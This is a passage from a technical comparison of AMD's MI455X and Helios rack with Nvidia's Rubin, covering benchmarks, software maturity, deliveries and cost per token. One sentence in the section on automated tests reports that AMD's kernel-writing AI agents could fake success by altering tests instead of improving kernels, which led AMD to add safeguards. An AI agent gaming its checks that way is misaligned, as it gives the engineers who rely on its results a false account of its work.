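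The two numbers are consistent for a standard rack if each retimer handles eight lanes, since 85% of 5,184 lanes would then require 551 retimers. But Shan and colleagues also give the 85% specifically for Meta's deployment, where the racks have half as many switches and a smaller model of switch, so standard racks may not need retimers on as many links.

Shan and colleagues also object to the flyover cables. The switch trays contain 1,728 of them, and each compute tray has up to 12 more between the GPUs and the network cards, packed in beside the cooling tubes. Workers can damage any of these cables or connect them badly. Nvidia had trouble with flyover cables in an earlier rack and designed its Vera Rubin trays without them. By the time Nvidia announced this, according to Shan and colleagues, AMD could no longer change Helios. They reported in July that racks were slow to get through production.

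AMD says the retimers add signal margin, so links keep working despite small differences between parts, aging and temperature changes. It also says the flyover cables improve manufacturing yield and long-term reliability, and that customers often value these more than having fewer components.

AMD's explanation of the retimers is consistent with the criticism, because a link with plenty of margin would not need them. AMD compares the cables with long traces on a circuit board, while Shan and colleagues compare them with Nvidia's newer cable-free trays. Cables can be better than long traces and still make a tray harder to assemble. Nvidia's decision to abandon cables supports the concern about assembly, and AMD has not published yield or failure rates that would address it.

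## Measured performance, software and deliveries

At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, AMD reported four measurements of the MI455X and the ratio of each to the MI355X's result. The table uses ServeTheHome's account of the talk. Dividing each measurement by its ratio gives an approximate result for the MI355X.

| Measurement | MI455X | Share of peak | AMD's ratio | Implied MI355X result | Share of peak |
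|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit matrix arithmetic | 20 PFLOPS | 50% | 3.3 | 6.1 PFLOPS | 60% |
| Memory bandwidth in an attention kernel | 20 TB/s | 86% | 3.8 | 5.3 TB/s | 66% |
| Scale-up bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 89% | 3.5 | 0.91 TB/s | 85% |
| Scale-out bandwidth | 190 GB/s | 95% of one card | 2 | 95 GB/s | 95% |

These results change the estimates for the hypothetical model with 400 billion 4-bit weights. At 20 TB/s, a single user gets at most 100 tokens per second instead of 116. At 20 PFLOPS, a 10,000-token prompt takes 0.4 seconds instead of 0.2. Reaching 20 PFLOPS at 20 TB/s requires 1,000 operations per byte, which means a batch of about 250 tokens sharing each fetch of the weights, compared with 432 at the peak figures.

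The scale-out result almost certainly comes from a single network card, because AMD reports twice the MI355X's result and one Vulcano card has twice the bandwidth of the MI355X's card (200 GB/s versus 100 GB/s). The measurement therefore doesn't test the 600 GB/s that AMD advertises for three cards.

### Why arithmetic falls further below its peak than bandwidth

To use nearly all the memory bandwidth, the chip mainly has to keep enough requests waiting at the memory controllers. If one WGP falls behind, requests from the others keep the controllers busy. Most of the remaining loss comes from the DRAM pausing to refresh its cells and switch between rows.

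Matrix units can't compensate for one another in this way. Each one needs the right numbers in its own registers on time, and it can't recover cycles lost to waiting. In the earlier example with 256-wide tiles, the L2 cache could supply enough data for only 69% of the peak unless WGPs shared tiles. The same limit applies to 4-bit numbers, because the tiles contain half as much data but the matrix units process them twice as fast.

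Matrices also have to divide evenly among the WGPs. A result of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers has 256 tiles of 256 by 256, so every WGP gets exactly one. A slightly larger result, 4,096 by 4,352, has 272 tiles. After the first 256, only 16 are left, and 240 WGPs are idle while the others finish. The multiplication then reaches at most 53% of the peak. Software can reduce the loss by using smaller tiles or splitting the last ones, but both methods have drawbacks.

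Power is probably another cause. The peak assumes a clock of 2.4 GHz, but busy matrix units can easily push a processor to its power limit, and it then lowers its clock. If the clock fell to 1.8 GHz, the highest possible 4-bit rate would be 30.2 PFLOPS, and AMD's 20 PFLOPS would be about two-thirds of that. The memory has its own clock, so its peak bandwidth would stay the same. ServeTheHome's account gives neither the clock speed nor the power during the test.

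The MI455X also reached a smaller share of its peak than the MI355X. If it had reached 60%, as the MI355X did, it would have delivered 24 PFLOPS. AMD quadrupled the peak 4-bit rate but raised L2 bandwidth only about 1.4-fold, so the matrix units are harder to keep supplied with data. The kernels were also new in August, and engineers may have made them faster since.

### An attention kernel that gained more than bandwidth did

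AMD measured the 20 TB/s in multi-head latent attention (MLA), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek that compresses the key-value cache. Peak memory bandwidth rose 2.9-fold, which can't fully explain the 3.8-fold gain. ServeTheHome describes the gain as "performance", so AMD may not have been comparing bandwidth.

The design of MLA may explain this. Each attention head in a layer compares the new token with earlier ones in a different way, but all the heads read the same compressed cache, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each byte. DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, has 128 heads per layer. With 8-bit numbers, its cache uses 576 bytes per token in each layer, and the chip performs about 279,000 operations on them, or 484 per byte.

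The arithmetic would run at 9.7 PFLOPS on the MI455X at 20 TB/s, or 48% of its peak 8-bit rate, and at 2.5 PFLOPS on the MI355X at 5.3 TB/s, or 51% of its peak. Arithmetic may therefore have limited the MI355X, in which case the 3.8-fold gain mostly reflects the fourfold increase in the 8-bit rate. This holds only if AMD ran all 128 heads on each GPU, because dividing them among several GPUs would have left each with much less arithmetic per byte.

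### The claim of 34 times the throughput

AMD wrote in its July launch release that the MI455X delivers 34 times the token throughput of the MI355X. That is far more than the increase in arithmetic throughput, memory bandwidth or total link bandwidth.

AMD says in a footnote that the figure comes from "measurements and calculations" from July 2026. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash with 4-bit numbers at low, medium and high interactivity, which is the number of tokens per second that each user receives. AMD does not state there what the three speeds were, which one produced the 34, how many GPUs it used or which part of the result it calculated.

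A high minimum speed can produce a very large ratio between two chips. Suppose an older chip takes 9 milliseconds to generate one token for everyone in a batch, plus 0.1 milliseconds for each user, and a newer chip is three times as fast at both. The table shows how many users each can serve at a given speed.

| Speed per user | Time allowed per token | Users, older chip | Users, newer chip | Ratio |
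|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens/s | 50 ms | 410 | 1,410 | 3.4 |
| 50 tokens/s | 20 ms | 110 | 510 | 4.6 |
| 100 tokens/s | 10 ms | 10 | 210 | 21 |

The MI355X can't serve any users above 111 tokens per second, so the ratio is infinite beyond that speed. AMD's figure of 34 is most likely so high because it compares the chips at a speed the MI355X can barely reach.

The links probably contributed too, because operators can speed up answers by dividing a model among more GPUs, and the MI355X's scale-up groups are limited to eight. An operator who accepts slower answers can expect a gain much closer to the three- or fourfold increases in AMD's Hot Chips measurements.

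### AMD's DeepSeek-R1 test

AMD published a more specific result in November. In an October test, the MI455X produced 21,333 tokens per second per GPU running DeepSeek-R1, according to Peddie. If all 72 GPUs in a Helios rack ran at that rate, the rack would produce about 1.5 million tokens per second.

AMD used the Offline scenario of MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons. In this scenario, all requests are available from the start and no user is waiting, so the system can group them into the most efficient batches. Peddie warns that the result therefore measures total output, not response time. AMD ran the test itself and did not submit the result to MLPerf.

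DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion weights per token, so 21,333 tokens per second require about 1.6 PFLOPS, not counting attention and prompt processing. That is 4% of the chip's peak 4-bit rate and 8% of the sustained rate AMD measured at Hot Chips for a single well-tuned kernel. Much of the remaining capacity probably goes unused while GPUs exchange data, or because many of the model's multiplications are too small to fill the matrix units.

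### MLPerf and InferenceX

All the MI455X measurements above come from AMD. The company's entry in the September 2026 round of MLPerf used the previous generation. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a cluster of 512 MI355X GPUs came first with DeepSeek-R1 in both the offline scenario and the server scenario, where requests arrive over time. The ranking reflects cluster size as well as chip speed, since the GB300 and GB200 systems Nvidia entered had 288 GPUs.

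SemiAnalysis also runs InferenceX, a benchmark that tracks how performance changes as developers improve the open-source software. The AMD results that Shan and colleagues discussed in July were for the MI355X and showed how much faster a chip can get after launch. In under 30 days, they write, software fixes made one large model, Kimi K2.5, up to 18 times as fast for individual users.

A new InferenceX test, AgentX, may suit the MI455X's large memory. It replays about three months of SemiAnalysis's sessions with AI coding agents. The median request has 140,000 input tokens and 396 output tokens, and most of the input repeats earlier text, so a system that keeps old key-value caches can avoid much of the computation. Shan and colleagues estimate DeepSeek-R1's cache at 290 MB for 8,192 tokens, which comes to about 5 GB for a request of median length.

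### Software support at launch

ROCm is AMD's software platform for GPUs, the counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. In the launch release, AMD wrote that leading open-source frameworks were "already enabled" on the MI455X. It named PyTorch, a library for building and running models, and vLLM and SGLang, which serve trained models to users.

Two days later, Shan and colleagues published a much less favorable account, based largely on the public code. The lowest software layer was in place, since AMD had been adding the gfx1250 instruction set to the LLVM compiler since 2025, but Shan and colleagues found gaps in the layers above it.

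| Software | State in July 2026, according to Shan and colleagues |
|---|---|
| PyTorch | Support merged, but it needed an unreleased version of ROCm |
| AITER and FlyDSL (kernel libraries) | Well over 100 proposed changes since spring, about a quarter of them closed without merging |
| SGLang | AMD built a nightly version but did not test it |
| vLLM | Four models ran in a simulator and on early chips, with unstable results |
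| MoRI (communication between GPUs) | SGLang used a version from before gfx1250 support, and vLLM left MoRI out |

Both accounts can be accurate, because "enabled" may mean only that the software runs, while an operator also needs it to be fast, stable and correct.

The most important gap was in wide expert parallelism, a way of spreading a mixture-of-experts model over many GPUs. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. With eight GPUs, each holds 32 experts, but with 64 GPUs, each holds only four. That frees memory for key-value caches, so the system can serve larger batches and each expert gets more tokens at once. Nvidia reports up to 2.28 times the output per GPU from this method on its own hardware.

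Shan and colleagues found that no layer of the public software had a working version for the MI455X. The available SGLang recipes for DeepSeek's models ran on a single node, so they did not use the 72-GPU network that distinguishes Helios from AMD's earlier systems. However, the kernels for wide expert parallelism did not depend on the old 64-thread wavefront, and Shan and colleagues expected them to work once AMD connected the newer version of MoRI to SGLang.

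Support was further along for disaggregated inference, in which some GPUs process prompts and others generate the answers. The two groups must exchange key-value caches, and MoRI's code for this runs on the host processor, so it doesn't depend on the GPU's instruction set. DeepSeek-R1's 290 MB cache for an 8,192-token prompt would take about 0.16 milliseconds to cross the MI455X's scale-up links at their peak rate. AMD had tested such transfers with its own serving program, ATOM, but on MI355X systems.

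### Automated tests and the shortage of GPUs

Developers change vLLM and SGLang constantly, and any change can break support for a particular chip. The projects therefore run automated tests, the most useful of which block a change until it passes. AMD aimed to have nightly vLLM and SGLang tests running on the MI455X by the July launch. Shan and colleagues report that AMD missed this target and moved the date to October, but was still trying to finish in August or September.

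An error on the MI355X shows why these tests matter. DeepSeek-R1 normally scored about 94% on the GSM8K math problems, but only about 80% when the system handled exactly 64 requests at once. An earlier, worse form of the error produced fluent but wrong answers and a score of zero. AMD traced that form to a 4-bit kernel that used memory without setting its contents, and fixed it in June. AMD attributed the remaining error to rare numerical cases and declined to make it a priority.

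According to Shan and colleagues, AMD's engineers complain most about a lack of stable GPU clusters for development and testing. In the week of the launch, AMD's vLLM team fell behind on its tests because managers had moved its machines to other work. AMD expected 2,000 more MI355X chips for internal use that month and another 6,000 GPUs later in the year, a mix of the MI355X and the older MI325X. Even with these additions, Shan and colleagues estimate that AMD would have less than a tenth of the stable capacity that Nvidia gives its developers.

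The need for GPUs is also growing because AMD increasingly relies on AI agents to write software, and each agent needs hardware to test its code. One of AMD's agents, GEAK, rewrote a kernel for the MI355X and made a complete model about 22% faster. AMD had to add safeguards because agents could fake success by changing the test instead of improving the kernel.

Gaps in open-source software matter less to the largest customers, which have their own software, than to smaller cloud companies that depend on vLLM or SGLang and have to wait for the public versions to improve. Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, described using the company's Claude model over a weekend to get Anthropic's internal inference software running on AMD hardware. AMD and Anthropic have also agreed to use Claude to speed up work on ROCm.

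Shan and colleagues, critics with some sympathy for AMD, once gave it no chance of catching up with Nvidia in AI accelerators. In July they gave it a "great chance of success" if it solved its shortage of development GPUs and its problems with rack production.

### From samples to the first racks

AMD (2025) wrote in its third-quarter results that Oracle would start deploying 50,000 MI450 series GPUs in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI would start deploying its first gigawatt in the second half of 2026.

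Earlier in 2026, SemiAnalysis predicted samples and low-volume production in the second half of the year, but no mass production until the second quarter of 2027. AMD's software chief, Anush Elangovan, called the assessment wrong and wrote that the system was on target for the second half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*. HotHardware's *AMD Says Report Of Delayed Instinct MI455X AI Accelerator Launch Is Total BS* noted that "shipments" can mean anything from early samples to large deployments, so the two positions did not necessarily conflict.

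AMD's later statements seem to disagree about when the product arrived, but they describe different stages.

| When | What AMD announced |
|---|---|
| First-quarter earnings call, 2026 | Lead customers were receiving samples |
| 23 July | Helios was in full production |
| 23 July | Shipments would start at the end of the third quarter |
| 23 July | OpenAI would bring its first systems online from the fourth quarter |
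| 3 November | AMD had started shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter |

The first entry is Mujtaba's *AMD Has Begun Sampling MI450 GPUs* (2026). The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026) reported that shipments would begin "in the coming months", and Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) gave a more exact date. "Full production" in July therefore meant that factories were making the final product, which had not yet shipped to customers.

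On the November earnings call, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first Helios racks online (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). She reported "very strong performance" from these systems but gave no figures. Peddie adds that the server maker Supermicro began shipping Helios in early November, and Su expected Dell, HPE and Lenovo to follow during the fourth quarter.

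The first deliveries were on or close to AMD's own schedule. SemiAnalysis had also predicted that customers would not generate their first production tokens on the system until the second quarter of 2027. That looks too pessimistic, since Su told analysts that customers were already running their latest models on Helios, though they may not have been serving the public with them. Meta was still at the testing stage, according to a Reuters report cited in 박's *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑* (2026).

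The size of the deliveries is much less clear, because AMD does not publish unit sales. Oracle's 50,000 GPUs would fill about 694 racks. At 245 kW per rack, OpenAI's first gigawatt would power about 4,100 racks, or more than 290,000 GPUs, ignoring the power used by the building itself. A customer's "first racks" could be a tiny fraction of these totals.

AMD forecast revenue of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter, up from $13.4 billion in the third. The increase could reflect a rapid rise in Helios shipments, but AMD's server processors are also selling well, and the company does not report the two separately. In July, Shan and colleagues described slow rack production and reliability problems in the cabling that connects the trays. SemiAnalysis's prediction about mass production could therefore still prove correct, even though the first racks arrived well before 2027.

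## Comparison with Nvidia's Rubin

Rubin is Nvidia's 2026 data-center GPU and the main competitor to the MI455X. Like AMD's chip, it comes mainly in a rack of 72, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which also has 36 of Nvidia's Vera host processors. Nvidia's architecture article describes a package with two compute dies, each as large as the reticle limit allows. Together they have 336 billion transistors and 224 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), Nvidia's counterpart to the WGP. Each SM has four matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. Eight stacks of HBM4 hold 288 GB.

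### Nvidia's October cuts

In July, Nvidia specified a memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s and a scale-up bandwidth of 3.6 TB/s for Rubin. By late October, its product page listed 19.2 TB/s and 3 TB/s. The rack's compute rates and memory capacity did not change, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) describes the lower figures as final.

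Most published comparisons of the two chips date from July and use the old numbers. With the new numbers, the MI455X's lead in memory bandwidth grows from 6% to 21%, and it leads by 20% in scale-up bandwidth, where the two chips were previously tied. The 3.2 TB/s that AMD measured on its scale-up links is now higher than Rubin's theoretical peak.

Nvidia cut memory bandwidth more deeply on the HGX Rubin NVL8, an eight-GPU server. PCWPlus reports that the server's total fell from 176 TB/s to 130 TB/s, which is about 16 TB/s per GPU.

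### The three chips side by side

All arithmetic rates in the table are peak rates without sparsity. The FP32 and FP64 rows give vector rates.

| Specification | MI355X | MI455X | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 10.1 PFLOPS | 40.3 PFLOPS | 35 PFLOPS |
| FP8 | 5.0 PFLOPS | 20.1 PFLOPS | 17.5 PFLOPS |
| FP16, BF16 | 2.5 PFLOPS | 5.0 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS |
| FP32 | 157 TFLOPS | 315 TFLOPS | 130 TFLOPS |
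| FP64 | 78.6 TFLOPS | 5 TFLOPS | 33 TFLOPS |
| Memory | 288 GB HBM3E | 432 GB HBM4 | 288 GB HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Scale-up bandwidth, both directions | 1.07 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| Process | TSMC N3P, N6 | TSMC N2, N3P | TSMC 3 nm |
| Transistors | 185 billion | 320 billion | 336 billion |
| Maximum power | 1.4 kW | 2.5 kW | About 2.3 kW (unofficial) |

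AMD's product page for the MI455X lists no wattage, but a July brochure (AMD, 2026) gives a maximum board power of 2,500 W. This figure replaces the estimates based on the rack's cooling limit. At that power, the 72 GPUs in a Helios rack can use up to 180 kW of the rack's 245 kW, and the MI455X's peak 4-bit throughput per watt is about 2.2 times that of the MI355X.

Rubin's power draw is less certain. AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin*, a weak source, gives about 1.8 kW in an efficient mode and 2.3 kW in a fast one. As a partial check, Nvidia's product page describes a 100 MW data center with 40,000 Rubin GPUs. That is 2.5 kW per GPU, including power for everything else in the building, so the GPUs themselves must draw well below that. At 2.3 kW, Rubin's peak 4-bit rate per watt would be about 6% lower than the MI455X's, a difference too small to mean much given the source.

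An earlier Nvidia table, reproduced by Wccftech, also lists Rubin at 400 TFLOPS for multiplying FP32 matrices and 200 TFLOPS for FP64 matrices. Those rates are so far above the vector rates that Nvidia's software probably builds each multiplication out of several lower-precision ones. By the matrix rates, Rubin is ahead of the MI455X in FP32 as well. But for 8-bit integers, Rubin has only 0.25 POPS compared with the MI455X's 5, so an operator with an 8-bit integer model would have to convert it to another format to use most of Rubin's speed.

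### Which chip leads in FP4?

AMD's brochure claims a 15% lead over Rubin, which is correct for the figures of 40.26 PFLOPS for the MI455X and 35 for Rubin. The same calculation gives a lead of 15% for FP8 and 26% for 16-bit formats. XPU.pub compares the same 40.26 PFLOPS with 50 for Rubin, which would put Nvidia 24% ahead.

Nvidia rates Rubin at 50 PFLOPS for "NVFP4 inference" and 35 PFLOPS for "NVFP4 training". These labels are misleading, because footnotes on the product page show that the 50 is a sparse figure and the 35 a dense one. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* also lists the 50 as "with sparsity". An ordinary model running without sparsity has a ceiling of 35 PFLOPS.

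Rubin applies sparsity to a model's intermediate results while the model runs. In each group of four values, it keeps two and sets the others to zero, and the matrix unit then skips the zeros. The older kind of sparsity requires developers to prune a model's weights and usually retrain the model. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) write in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* that nobody used that kind on Nvidia's chips.

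In attention, the chip first calculates the scores for earlier tokens at the dense rate. It then discards half the scores, which halves the work in softmax and the next multiplication. If softmax would have turned four scores into weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03, keeping the largest two loses a tenth of the total weight. If all four weights would have been 0.25, it loses half.

Ibarra and colleagues wrote in July that Nvidia had published no accuracy data for sparsity. Nvidia presented some at Hot Chips in August, and sparse results were close to dense ones on several benchmarks, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Nvidia also said that most models need no changes and that operators can turn sparsity on with a flag. These are Nvidia's own tests, and operators would need to repeat them with their own models.

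Skipping half the work in every multiplication would double the rate to 70 PFLOPS, which is more than the 50 Nvidia lists. The rate would be 50 PFLOPS if about 60% of the arithmetic ran in sparse form and the rest stayed dense, but Nvidia does not explain the ratio on its product page.

Rubin's 35 petaflops should therefore be compared with AMD's 40.26, since both figures are dense. The 50-petaflop figure matters only if a model stays accurate with half of these values missing, and even then mainly for long prompts and large batches. It does little to speed up a single user's answers, because the chip still has to read every weight.

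### Three-bit weights

Rubin's matrix units can also read weights stored in three bits each. This new feature could help the single user and is unrelated to the 50 PFLOPS figure.

Ibarra and colleagues explain how it works. Software divides the weights into blocks of 8 by 64 and gives each block a table of eight FP8 values. Each weight is stored as a number from 0 to 7, which says which entry to use. If the number is 5, the matrix unit takes entry 5 from the block's table and multiplies with that. The tables add little to the size:

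3 + (8 × 8) ÷ 512 = 3.125 bits per weight

The multiplication runs in FP8, so it peaks at 17.5 PFLOPS, half of Rubin's dense 4-bit rate. The benefit is that the weights take up less memory. The earlier hypothetical model with 600 billion weights takes up 319 GB in MXFP4, too much for one Rubin, but only 234 GB at 3.125 bits per weight, which fits.

Three-bit weights could also make text generation faster on Rubin than on the MI455X, despite Rubin's lower bandwidth. For each token, the chip must read 32 billion weights, or 12.5 GB in this format. At 19.2 TB/s, that limits a single user to about 1,540 tokens per second, compared with 1,370 for the MI455X reading MXFP4.

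It is unclear whether they are accurate enough. A developer can place the eight values wherever a block's weights cluster, which no fixed format allows. But 512 weights have to share one table, while NVFP4 has a separate scale for every 16 weights. Ibarra and colleagues expect accuracy to depend on how well software chooses the tables and on whether sensitive layers stay in a larger format.

The MI455X has no 3-bit mode in its matrix units. Its nearest equivalent is the 4-bit lookup table, which occupies the vector units. Both chips have the E5M3 scale format, which Ibarra and colleagues found in Nvidia's documentation of Rubin's instructions. Shan and colleagues, writing two days later for the same newsletter, present the format as a difference between CDNA 5 and Rubin.

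### Twelve slower stacks or eight faster ones

At launch, the two chips had nearly the same memory bandwidth. AMD used twelve stacks at a modest speed, while Nvidia used eight at a speed well above the HBM4 standard's 8 Gbit/s.

| | Data pins | Speed per pin | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI455X | 24,576 | 7.6 Gbit/s | 23.3 TB/s |
| Rubin, July | 16,384 | 10.7 Gbit/s | 22 TB/s |
| Rubin, October | 16,384 | 9.4 Gbit/s | 19.2 TB/s |

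Shan and colleagues write that Nvidia raised its target to close the gap with the MI455X. In July they called this a worthwhile gamble because Nvidia had nearly matched AMD with a third fewer memory stacks. After the October cut, Rubin's memory pins run 17% above the standard's speed, down from 34%.

The cut also raised the number of operations Rubin must perform per byte of memory traffic to reach its dense 4-bit peak, from 1,590 to about 1,820. The MI455X needs 1,728, so neither chip has a real advantage here.

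The two chips differ much more in memory capacity. A model with 400 billion weights takes up 225 GB in NVFP4, a format both chips appear able to run, leaving 207 GB free on the MI455X and 63 GB on Rubin. At 10 GB of cache per long conversation, as in the earlier example, AMD's chip has room for 20 conversations and Nvidia's for six. AMD's chip can therefore serve more than three times as many users with 1.5 times the total memory.

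Three-bit weights would also narrow this gap. Ibarra and colleagues give the example of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. It takes up about 1,094 GB in the 3-bit format and fits on four Rubins, compared with six in the 4-bit NVFP4 format. Four MI455X chips can hold the NVFP4 version.

Nvidia partly makes up for its smaller HBM with memory on the host processor. Each Vera processor has up to 1.5 TB and serves two GPUs, so each GPU's share is up to 750 GB, about three times as much as in a standard Helios tray. The NVLink-C2C link to this memory carries 1.8 TB/s, both directions combined, for each pair of GPUs. If the two GPUs share the link equally, a 10 GB cache takes about 22 milliseconds to move, compared with 78 on the MI455X. An operator with many idle conversations might therefore prefer Rubin, while one with many active conversations might prefer the MI455X.

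### More silicon for slightly more speed

Rubin's two dies are at the reticle limit, so their combined area is at most 1,716 mm². The MI455X's compute and base dies total 3,470 mm², about twice as much, and its peak dense 4-bit throughput is 15% higher. Rubin therefore has about 1.8 times the peak 4-bit throughput per square millimeter, even though it is made on an older process than AMD's compute dies.

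Shan and colleagues take this as evidence that AMD is behind in chip architecture and has to use more silicon to compensate. The transistor counts complicate that argument, because the MI455X has slightly fewer transistors than Rubin and, by this measure, does about 21% more 4-bit arithmetic per transistor. AMD's dies have a much lower transistor density on average. Area is still the better guide to cost, because manufacturers pay by the wafer and N2 wafers are expensive.

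The basic blocks are almost equally fast. Dividing the peak FP8 rates by the number of blocks gives 78.6 TFLOPS for AMD's WGP and 78.1 TFLOPS for Nvidia's SM. AMD's 15% lead comes almost entirely from having 256 blocks instead of 224.

### Large and small matrix tiles

Nvidia and AMD feed these blocks differently. In Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, two SMs can already work together on one matrix instruction. In Rubin, Nvidia doubled the depth K, so a multiplication that took four steps now takes two. AMD mostly kept its 16 × 16 tiles.

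A matrix unit with a 128 by 128 tile would use each input 128 times, compared with 16 on the MI455X. AMD's software has to compensate by keeping a large block of results in registers and running many small instructions on it. Nvidia's approach should need less data movement per operation but wastes more work on small matrices.

Nvidia also stores the results in a separate memory beside the matrix units. Ibarra and colleagues report that this memory grew from 512 to 576 columns, and that the extra columns can hold block scales. Rubin's shared memory, the counterpart to AMD's LDS, can reach 328 KB per SM in a special mode, up from 228 KB. The MI455X has 320 KB. Shan and colleagues write that this is more than its Nvidia counterparts have, which is true of Blackwell and of Rubin's default setting, but not of Rubin's special mode.

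AMD and Nvidia also found similar ways to move expert weights. On Blackwell, software had to rewrite a tile-copy descriptor in memory whenever it switched to another expert. Rubin's copy instruction can override the address, so one descriptor covers all the experts. The MI455X keeps its descriptors in registers, where a program can change the address without writing to memory.

### NVLink or Ethernet

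NVLink, Nvidia's own scale-up network, uses a switch that Nvidia designed for a rack of 72 GPUs. According to Shan and colleagues, each switch chip carries 28.8 Tbit/s, which is exactly 400 Gbit/s for each GPU. AMD uses larger Broadcom switches and leaves some of their lanes idle.

Because Nvidia designed the switch, it could also add hardware that sums some of the GPUs' partial results as they cross the network. ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips talk lists 130 TFLOPS for this in-network compute.

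Rubin also spends less time on coordination. On Blackwell, a GPU that sends data to another has to wait until the data is in place and then set a flag to signal that it has arrived. On Rubin, the receiving GPU counts the writes as they arrive and detects the end of the transfer when the count is complete. This matters most for the short messages that GPUs exchange while generating text.

Nvidia claims more than twice the throughput on complex workloads, a third of the latency and ten times the packet rate of "off-the-shelf Ethernet". ServeTheHome instead reports ten times lower latency from the Hot Chips talk, but it wrote the article live and may have applied the factor of ten to the wrong metric. Neither Nvidia nor ServeTheHome names UALoE as the baseline. AMD uses off-the-shelf switches but its own slimmed-down controllers, so Nvidia's ratios may not apply to Helios. AMD has not published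 a latency figure that would settle this.

Nvidia's control over the whole rack probably helps most in manufacturing. Nvidia says workers can assemble a compute tray in one minute, down from hours, because the tray has no cables, hoses or fans. AMD argues that merchant switches keep customers from being tied to a proprietary network. For now that freedom is limited, since only Broadcom sells a suitable switch.

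### Helios and the Vera Rubin NVL72

Both racks hold 72 GPUs, so most of the ratios between the chips carry over.

| Specification | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Helios compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP4 | 2,899 PFLOPS | 2,520 PFLOPS | +15% |
| HBM4 capacity | 31.1 TB | 20.7 TB | +50% |
| HBM4 bandwidth | 1,678 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s | +20% |
| Scale-up bandwidth | 259 TB/s | 216 TB/s | +20% |
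| Scale-out bandwidth | 28.8 or 43.2 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s | −11% or +33% |
| Host processors | 18 | 36 | Half as many |
| Host memory | 18 TB (standard trays) | Up to 54 TB | A third as much |

If the first row used Nvidia's sparse rate of 3,600 PFLOPS, Helios would be 19% behind. The scale-out row depends on whether the buyer chooses two or three network cards per GPU.

A model with 10 trillion weights takes up 5.6 TB in NVFP4, so either rack can hold it. This would leave 25.5 TB for caches in Helios and 15.1 TB in the Vera Rubin rack. Tom's Hardware considers memory one of AMD's strongest advantages. It warns against drawing many conclusions from peak arithmetic rates and adds that AMD expects real performance to be much lower.

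### Tokens per dollar

AMD claims that Helios delivers up to 30% more inference tokens per dollar than Nvidia's rack. If the two racks cost the same, a 15% lead in arithmetic or a 20% lead in bandwidth would not be enough to produce that gain. AMD would need a lower price, or workloads in which the extra memory allows much larger batches.

Ibarra and colleagues estimate that Rubin costs its owner $3.57 per GPU-hour, including the data center and electricity. If an MI455X produced as many tokens as a Rubin, it could cost at most about $2.75 per hour to reach AMD's figure. If it produced 20% more, it could cost $3.30.

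The calculation is different for the largest customers, because AMD has promised OpenAI and Meta stock in return for large purchases. Shan and colleagues estimate that the stock could be worth about 105% of what they pay. The full amount depends on how much they buy and on AMD's share price reaching $600. Other buyers get no such rebate, so they cannot use these deals to estimate their own cost per token.

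Nvidia mainly compares Rubin with its own older products. It claims that Rubin delivers ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the Blackwell-generation GB200 rack, at a tenth of the cost per token. The tokens-per-megawatt figure comes from a test by the cloud company CoreWeave, which ran DeepSeek-R1 on a pre-production Vera Rubin rack and published the results in July. The tenfold gain applies at about 150 tokens per second per user, and the GB200 was running software from 2025.

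Ibarra and colleagues compared CoreWeave's results with their own July 2026 measurements of the GB300, a newer Blackwell rack. Rubin's output per megawatt was about twice the GB300's at up to 100 tokens per second per user, four times at around 200, and 5.4 times at 300. The last ratio is so large because the GB300 can barely reach that speed.

Both companies have results for DeepSeek-R1, but the results are not directly comparable. AMD's 21,333 tokens per second per GPU works out to 6.3 million tokens per second per megawatt for a 245 kW rack. CoreWeave's Rubin rack produced 96,446 tokens per second per megawatt at 300 tokens per second per user. The 65-fold difference comes mostly from the test conditions, since AMD's test had no speed requirement for individual users.

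No independent test appears to have compared the MI455X and Rubin under equal conditions yet. As of July, both AMD and Nvidia had committed to submitting results to InferenceX, Nvidia by the end of the third quarter. At Hot Chips, Nvidia reported that Rubin delivered up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 on the AgentX workload, but it again compared Rubin only with its own hardware.

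### When Rubin shipped

Rubin reached customers slightly earlier than the MI455X. Google Cloud had a Vera Rubin system running for a London startup, Ineffable Intelligence, by 21 July, two days before AMD launched its chip. *Nvidia Rubin Architecture* (Peterson, 2026) dates Rubin's volume shipments to August and describes it in mid-November as available but scarce at Oracle, CoreWeave, Crusoe and Google Cloud. AMD also began volume shipments in the third quarter.
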